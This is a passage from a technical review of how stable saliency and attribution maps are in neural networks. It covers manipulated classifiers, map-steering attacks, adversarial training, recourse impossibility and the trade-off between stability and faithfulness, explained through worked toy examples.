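With images, the slice has to be estimated. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images have too few close neighbours for this, so they trained a network to compress and reconstruct images, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They then built manipulated classifiers whose gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients maps all displayed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the SSIM between the maps and the target was around 0.8. After projection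 onto the estimated slice, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, so most of the manipulation was off the slice. The projected maps were also harder to manipulate when the attacker trained against them directly.

These experiments change the network, whereas attribution fragility involves changing the image while the network stays fixed. The findings plausibly carry over, since a pattern of tiny signed changes resembles nothing in natural photographs and so probably moves an image off the slice, but Anders and colleagues did not test this. A defender of the gradient could also point out that the manipulated loan model really would treat an applicant with mismatched tax and income very differently, and that its gradient correctly reflects this.

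### A map that covers only part of a prediction

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) attribute the problem to a mismatch between the network and the method. Their attack changes the label while trying to keep the map looking normal, the reverse of a prediction-preserving perturbation. It worked so well that they conjectured a "prediction-interpretation gap", in which a map only partly describes a classifier's behaviour, so an attacker can control the map and the prediction separately.

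To test this, they chose a wrong class and a target map at random for each image, then searched for a perturbation that produced both. The target map was a randomly placed rectangle or circle. They attacked a ResNet with four kinds of map:

- The gradient map.
- Class activation maps, which weight the features of the last convolutional layer by their importance to the class.
- MASK, which searches for a small region whose replacement lowers the class probability.
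- RTS, a second network that learns to predict the map directly.

The classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 99% to 100% of cases. The table shows the average distance of the resulting maps from the target and from the map of the unaltered image.

| Map | Distance to target | Distance to original map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Class activation | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
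| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

For three of the methods, the attacker could choose the saliency map almost freely. The gradient map moved toward the target much less convincingly, although Zhang and colleagues describe all four maps as far closer to it.

They suspect that the gap exists because each method looks at only one aspect of the network, such as its slopes or its internal features, so an attacker only needs to manipulate that aspect. Transfer tests are consistent with this explanation. Perturbations that kept the gradient map close to the original left the maps from the other three methods 0.22 to 0.24 away from their originals, about as far as an ordinary attack that ignored maps did (0.22 to 0.28).

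They also show why integrated gradients should resist their attack, which changes the prediction. With the unaltered image as baseline, completeness means that the scores for the altered image add up to the change in the class probability. If the probability rises by 0.9, the absolute scores must total at least 0.9. When a perturbation preserves the prediction, the change is about zero, and completeness doesn't limit how large the scores can be, since +5 and −5 also add up to zero.

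One of their experiments separates the method from the model. They retrained RTS without changing the classifier, rewarding RTS for changing its map whenever their attack had changed the label. The retrained RTS produced almost the same maps as before on clean images, but its maps now revealed the attack. RTS must therefore have caused part of the gap. But the reward did not train RTS to keep its map stable when the label stays the same.

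Otherwise, the gap conjecture fits the rival views too easily. Ghorbani and colleagues would point out that the gradient map is still the correct gradient at the altered image, and a critic of the method would blame the method for the missing part of the explanation.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) provides a cleaner test by comparing saliency maps from two networks that behave identically. The first network has three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and was trained on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second network, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If a unit computes w·x + b, changing its bias to b − w·m gives the same result for the input x + m.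 The two networks therefore have the same weights, activations and accuracy (98.3%), so any difference between their maps must come from the method.

Suppose a technician recalibrates the alarm's sensors to read 1 lower, and changes the alarm's constant to match. The readings (0.51, 0.50) become (−0.49, −0.50), and the alarm sounds when it did before. The gradient is still (1, 0), but gradient times input changes from (0.51, 0) to (−0.49, 0), so the sensor that set off the alarm now seems to count against it sounding. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also gives (−0.49, 0), because a reading of 0 now means what a reading of 1 used to mean.

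Kindermans and colleagues also tried patterned shifts, adding the same picture to every digit. One test used a checkerboard, and in another they computed the shift needed to make the saliency map show a drawing of a cat. Gradient times input gives a pixel the score ŝ when its shifted value equals ŝ divided by its gradient, so the shift is that quotient minus the original value. They limited each shift to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and the map for a digit then showed a cat.

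| Attribution method | All pixels lowered by 1 | Picture added to all images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| Pattern attribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated gradients, baseline set to the data's lowest value | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
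| LRP | Different map | Different map |

A constant shift does not affect the gradient or guided backpropagation, because both depend only on weights and activations, which are identical in the two networks. Pattern attribution passes because it learns its patterns from how pixels vary together in the data, and adding a constant does not change that. SmoothGrad passes if the method it averages passes, and otherwise fails.

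Integrated gradients can be fixed by adding to the baseline the same picture that was added to the data. Every point on the path then keeps its position relative to the data, so the map is the same for any shift. The fault therefore lies in keeping the baseline fixed when the data shift, and the integral itself is sound. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data in a way that undoes the shift would fix many of the methods. They add that a person would notice a cat in a digit's map but might not notice the equivalent in sound or text.

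Failing a shift test is the clearest evidence of a fault in some methods, but that fault is different from attribution fragility. The raw gradient passes every shift test, yet its maps are easy to scramble. Pattern attribution also passes them all, yet Dombrowski and colleagues steered its maps to chosen targets. Integrated gradients fails with the wrong baseline, but its maps were the hardest to scramble.

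Changing only the explanation method can also reduce fragility. Smoothing the explanation undid manipulations without retraining the network, and Lin and colleagues' limit on how much feature-removal scores can change does not depend on the network's curvature.

### The same gradient on differently trained networks

The opposite experiment keeps the gradient formula and changes the network. Researchers have mostly done this with adversarial training or related methods that also make predictions harder to attack. The saliency maps of these networks look much better to people, but they are not necessarily more stable, as a linear classifier shows.

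Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, begin with a classifier that predicts one of two classes by the sign of x·z, where x is the input and z is the weight vector, which is also the saliency map. The smallest perturbation that flips the prediction has length |x·z|/‖z‖. They call this distance the alignment between the input and its map, because it is largest when the two point in the same direction. For the input (3, 4), the distance is 3 with weights (1, 0). With weights (0.6, 0.8) it is 5, and the map is a scaled copy of the input. The second classifier is therefore more robust and has a clearer map, but its map is no more stable, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere and both maps were already perfectly stable.

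In deep networks the connection held on average. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned several versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying the strength of a penalty on large loss gradients. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the decision boundary. On digits it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, the two quantities were closely correlated on digits but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. Alignment also ignores the sign of the dot product between the image and the gradient. On ImageNet the median of that product was about zero, so for roughly half the photographs the map resembled the photographic negative more than the photograph.

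#### Maps that land on the object

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, varied both the method and the model, computing eight kinds of map on 1,500 ImageNet photographs for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one adversarially trained against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3. They argue that in robust networks the gradient at an image comes closer to the "normal" of the title, the direction at right angles to the nearest decision boundary. They also propose boundary-based integrated gradients, which uses the nearest misclassified image as its baseline.

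The table shows the share of the importance that fell inside a box drawn around the object.

| Attribution method | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

On the ordinary network, the choice among these methods changed the share by at most 0.09. Changing the training raised it by 0.07 to 0.20, depending on the method, so training mattered more. But this result depends on the measure used. Another score, based on how well the pixels with positive importance overlap the box, stayed between 0.33 and 0.39 for every method on both networks. The boxes could also cover up to 80% of a photograph, so a map with evenly spread importance would score well above zero.

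As evidence for their explanation, Wang and colleagues report that the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary fell from 8.48 for the ordinary network to 0.41 for the robust one. But they did not scale the gradients to a common length, and adversarial training makes gradients smaller. If both gradients shrink to a twentieth of their length, the distance between them also shrinks to a twentieth, even if their directions stay the same. Their supporting proposition assumes that the gradient map changes slowly around the image and infers that the map is close to the gradient at the boundary. A test of fragility needs the reverse inference, from closeness to the boundary gradient to a map that changes slowly.

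#### Why the maps become sparse

Maps of adversarially trained networks also tend to be sparse, with importance concentrated on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the kind of perturbation used in training. If an attacker can change each input value by up to ε, they can shift a linear score w·x by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such attacks therefore penalizes that sum. The weights (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) have almost the same Euclidean length, but their sums are 1 and 1.4, so training favors the sparse pair. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the penalty depends only on the Euclidean length of w, and training no longer favors sparse weights.

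They prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and a close variant of adversarial training. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained with larger per-pixel limits on the perturbation had sparser gradients with smaller totals, while training with a Euclidean limit did not increase sparsity. Yet the network that Wang and colleagues tested was trained with a Euclidean limit, and its maps still fell more on the object. "Clearer" thus covers at least three properties other than stability: resemblance to the image, concentration on the object, and sparsity.

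#### Steadier maps with a worse stability score

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi measured the sparsity and stability of saliency maps on the same networks. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with and without adversarial training, and compared maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that every version of the network classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels matter equally and close to 1 when a few pixels have all the importance. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and higher values mean less stable maps. The figures are for gradient maps.

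| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and the output-relative score worse in every case, including with integrated gradients. But when Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise and compared the maps by SSIM, the maps from adversarially trained networks were more stable.

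The conflict probably comes from the stability score, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output stable, so it shrinks the denominator. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 100% and its class scores by 0.5, a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes the robust network's map by only 60% and its class scores by 0.2, the ratio is 3, so the robust network gets a worse stability score even though its map changed less. Sparse maps also raise the numerator, because relative change is largest for pixels whose importance was close to zero. The finding that adversarial training makes explanations less stable relative to the output is therefore correct about the ratio, but it is weak evidence that the maps themselves are easier to change.

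Adding a layer that blurs the network's early features kept most of the sparsity and improved both measures. On Fashion-MNIST, the output-relative score for gradient maps fell from 13.12 to 11.77, still above the ordinary network's 11.03. Sixty-five graduate students rated from 1 to 5 whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blurring layer. However, the students judged only how the maps looked and were not shown how a map changed when the image did.

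Bhusal and colleagues did not attack the maps, so they did not measure the worst case. Their Imagenette result is also weak because the adversarially trained network was hardly robust, withstanding attacks on its predictions for only 12% of images. The steadier maps under noise may not carry over to other data. In the ExplainFooler tests on news items, the adversarially trained BERT had the least stable attributions of the three models.

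### Where the experiments leave the dispute

Neither the method nor the model is solely at fault, because changing either one alone can make saliency maps more stable. Some methods also fail the constant-shift test, and the network does not cause that error.

Changing the model and changing the method can sometimes produce the same improvement. If the alarm whose sensors always agree has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Training against perturbations of limited Euclidean length favours the shortest weight vector, (½, ½), which is exactly the map that Anders and colleagues get by projecting onto the data. The training removes from the model the part that the data leave unconstrained, while the projection removes it from the map. In this simple case, whether one blames the model or the method for the original map depends on which repair one has in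 mind.

A more direct test for real networks would run the top-k attack on projected maps of one ordinary network. If the projected maps barely changed, most of the fragility would come from slopes that training never constrained, as the critics of the method suspect. If they changed substantially, the network's response would have to curve sharply even along the manifold of realistic images, and the case that the network is at fault would be much stronger. Running the same attack on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with a comparison that ignores the gradient's length, would show whether clearer maps are harder to change.

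Neither test would settle what a map ought to measure. Suppose both sensors read about 0.5. The alarm that takes the larger reading and the one that takes the average agree on every ordinary day, and their projected maps are the same, (½, ½). If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the first alarm still sounds, but the average drops to about 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, and the second alarm stays silent. The raw gradients of the two alarms differ, but the projection removes the difference. A technician who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs the slopes that the projection removes.

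## Whether a good explanation has to be stable

The attacks expose a fault only if nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two arguments for this premise in 2018. The first is that an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant near it. The second is that someone can use an explanation in place of the model to predict its behavior on slightly different inputs only if the explanation does not change as soon as the input does.

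The argument from validity comes close to assuming its conclusion, since nothing in the definition of a gradient map requires it to describe neighbouring inputs. The argument from prediction is better because a user can check it. At readings of (0.51, 0.50), the two-sensor alarm has the gradient (1, 0), which correctly predicts how the score responds if either reading changes by 0.005. But if the second reading rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.09, and the gradient predicts no change. The gradient flips so close to this input because it is accurate only over a very short distance.

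### Debugging a model or learning about the world

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not think that every explanation has to be stable. They imagined an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with different bits of noise mattering in different images. An engineer debugging the classifier probably wants to see the noisy pixels, even though they make the map change from image to image. Someone who hopes to learn about the objects wants only the features that the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that, for that purpose, the explanation may need to be more robust than the model.

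*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) builds on this distinction and argues that robustness matters to the extent that an explanation should reveal real patterns in the world. It draws on an argument from the philosophy of science that a result is less likely to be an artefact of one method if several partly independent methods agree on it. For example, if two independent methods are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong only 4% of the time.

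Hancox-Li finds it troubling that LIME and SHAP scores can change when the input barely changes. Measurements have limited precision, so an instrument's error could determine which explanation a person receives. We also expect a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, and we expect similar events in the world to have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems.

The point about measurement is the most convincing, but it concerns ordinary error, which rarely resembles the worst perturbation an attacker can find. Ghorbani and colleagues reject the expectation about models when they say that both maps are correct. The argument from independent methods does not carry over to perturbed inputs, because two maps of nearly identical photographs, made with the same method and network, share almost every source of error. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right,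 and a method that gave every image the same map would produce perfect agreement.

Hancox-Li also thinks debugging needs more stability than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow. Engineers use explanations to decide which data to collect or how to combine features, and a pattern that holds for only one input is a poor guide to those decisions. Stability may not be necessary for checking that the outputs follow from the model's mathematics.

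### Models that change abruptly

Suppose a bank's model judges applicants by their savings if they earn less than 30,000 a year and by their debts if they earn more. It rejects one applicant who earns 29,900 for having too little savings and another who earns 30,100 for having too much debt. An explanation that attributed both rejections to the same mix of savings and debt would be stable, but it would describe neither decision correctly.

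The premise still fails if the outputs must also be similar, as Kiourti and colleagues require. The two applicants could have exactly the same score, and the alarm's score is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51).

### Useful advice cannot always change smoothly

The bank example is about recourse, or advice on how a person could change a decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that such advice can be incompatible with stability.

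Their definition starts with a person whose features are x and who can change them by a total distance of at most δ. The person is satisfied if the change brings a benefit of at least τ. With a credit score f, for example, the benefit of moving from x to y could be f(y) − f(x). Let T(x) be the set of all inputs that are within reach and bring enough benefit. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

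φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0

The attribution must point from the person's current features towards an input that would satisfy that person. If several directions would work, it can follow any of them, and if none would, it can be anything. This condition is easy to meet on its own, because a method can pick any y in T(x) and return y − x.

The theorem also requires the attribution to be continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the input changes. Under mild conditions on how the benefit depends on the model's output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

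The conflict already appears with one feature and the model f(x) = x². Suppose the person can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the score by at least 0.5. Increasing x by 1 changes the score by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. By symmetry, decreasing x by 1 is enough if x is at most 0.25.

| Position | Useful direction | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|
| x below −0.25 | Left | Negative |
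| x from −0.25 to 0.25 | Left or right | Negative or positive, but not zero |
| x above 0.25 | Right | Positive |

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between. A zero attribution gives no direction, even though a person in the middle would benefit from moving either way. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x for this model, so its attribution is zero at x = 0, which wrongly suggests that changing the feature would not help.

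The conflict disappears if the person needs a gain of 1.5. Moving right then works only if x is at least 0.25, and moving left works only if x is at most −0.25. Neither move works in between, so the attribution can pass through zero there without misleading anyone. The attribution 2x is therefore both continuous and recourse sensitive.

Fokkema and colleagues also built an image example. Their model computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background, and it rejects photographs with too little contrast. For one rejected photograph, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps were zero everywhere. SHAP gave all pixels a tiny negative score, and a version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. None of these maps showed that darkening the background would have helped, and darkening or brightening every pixel equally would not have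 changed the contrast.

The theorem does not cover every model, but Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial ones, including decision trees and neural networks. The form of stability it rules out, continuity, is very weak. A continuous attribution can still change completely within a distance too small to see, as gradient maps of softplus networks with a large β do. But the failure can be narrow. In the x² example, SmoothGrad never points the wrong way and fails only at x = 0. Its attributions are tiny close to zero, though, so a person at x = 0.01 might ignore a feature that could raise the model's score by 1.02.

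#### Ways round the theorem

When the aim is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues prioritise useful advice over stability. A counterfactual explanation that gives the nearest input with the desired outcome is always recourse sensitive. For a classifier with a preferred class, this explanation changes abruptly only where two or more such inputs are equally near. These ties take up no volume in the input space, but they still matter because everyone close to a tie has a near neighbour who would receive very different advice.

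Ties cannot occur if the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, one without dents or holes. The nearest such input is then always unique and moves continuously as the original input changes. Silencing the alarm is an example, because both readings have to fall to 0.3. The advice is (−0.21, −0.20) at (0.51, 0.50) and (−0.20, −0.21) at (0.50, 0.51), so it is useful and hardly changes. Few classifiers used in practice are this simple.

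Another option is to explain the decision with more abstract features. In the railway photograph example, "increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, even when no single map of pixel scores would suit them all.

An explanation could also give several attributions at once. Suppose a technician wants to set off the alarm when its readings are (0.11, 0.10) and can change them by a total distance of at most 0.22. Raising the first reading by 0.19 would work, and so would raising the second by 0.20, but raising both equally would take a distance of 0.27, which is over the limit. If the readings were (0.10, 0.11) instead, the smaller change would be to the second reading. An explanation that gives only the smallest change therefore switches from one sensor to the other, while one that gives both options barely changes. Fokkema and colleagues offer this as a preliminary idea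 and did not test it on real models.

### Stability and faithfulness

Many users want to know what the model computed rather than get advice. For them, the drawback of a stable explanation is that it may be less faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and tested it with six explanation methods and four network architectures. They also proved that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. Making a model robust may reduce its accuracy, however. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points.

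The size of the trade-off between stability and faithfulness depends on the definition of faithfulness. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), many measures of faithfulness reduce to comparing the explanation with the gradient, and Tan and Tian's measure does so when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. By such a measure, the gradient map is perfectly faithful, so any smoothing that changes it makes it less faithful.

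The smoothed map can do better on a measure that uses larger changes to the input. For the alarm at (0.51, 0.50), smoothing averages each sensor's slope over changes of up to 0.1 in either direction. Raising the first reading by 0.1 raises the score by 0.10, and lowering it by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.01, so the average slope is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. The second sensor's average slope is 0.45. The table shows how well each map predicts the score when one reading goes up or down by the given amount.

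| Change in one reading | Typical error of the gradient (1, 0) | Typical error of the smoothed map (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

The errors are root mean squares over the four possible changes. At (0.50, 0.51) the smoothed map becomes (0.45, 0.55), so the swap moves only a tenth of the importance. The smoothed map is more stable and more faithful than the gradient for a change of 0.1, but for a change of 0.005 the gradient is exact, and it could not be exact without being unstable.

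Sarpong and Commey gave this reply in July 2026. They conclude that stability and faithfulness are "not strictly opposed", and that the real tension is between accuracy at the input and accuracy averaged over a neighbourhood. They cite Yeh and colleagues, who showed that the map with the lowest infidelity is a smoothed gradient. Under certain conditions, smoothing an existing map also makes it less sensitive without raising its infidelity.

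Yeh and colleagues also give a reason to distrust an explanation that changes much faster than the model. They prove that its worst infidelity near an input cannot fall below a minimum that depends on how much more sensitive the explanation is than the model. If the alarm's first reading is lowered by 0.1, the gradient predicts that the output falls by 0.10 at (0.51, 0.50) and does not change at (0.50, 0.51). The true falls are 0.01 and zero. The predictions differ by 0.10 and the true values by only 0.01, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.09. This argument supports stability without assuming that similar inputs need similar explanations, because it applies only to changes in the map that the model's responses do not match.

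Experiments with other kinds of smoothing fit the same pattern. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that MeTFA, a method for stabilising attributions, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but significantly raised it on new, noise-robust ones. The gain is less impressive because the same paper introduced both the method and the new measures. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) are more critical of smoothing in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a substitute for the original ReLU network, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". They propose instead limiting how sharply the network itself responds to fine detail, which changes the model as well as its explanation.

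### The 2026 impossibility result concerns retrained models

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that one paper's "robustness" can be another's "stability" or even "fidelity". This overlap makes it easy to misread a theorem from May 2026. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. "Stable" here means that the same ranking applies to every model the training procedure might produce. "Faithful" means that the ranking follows each model's own importance scores, and "complete" means that it allows no ties.

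The proof is short. When two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must then place the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, and a complete ranking cannot leave the features tied, so no ranking can have all three properties. The proposed remedy, DASH, averages importance scores over many retrained models (at least 25 are recommended) and reports a tie between interchangeable features.

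Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. This instability is directly relevant to another of Hancox-Li's concerns, that an organisation could choose, from many equally accurate models, the one whose explanation looks most acceptable.

But the theorem does not show that attributions must be fragile when the input changes. Suppose two sensors nearly always agree, and one training run produces the score 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while another produces 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both models are linear, so changing the input cannot alter either gradient map, yet the two maps rank the sensors in opposite orders. Conversely, the alarm that takes the larger reading would have a gradient that flips when the readings change from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), even if its sensors were independent and it were never retrained.
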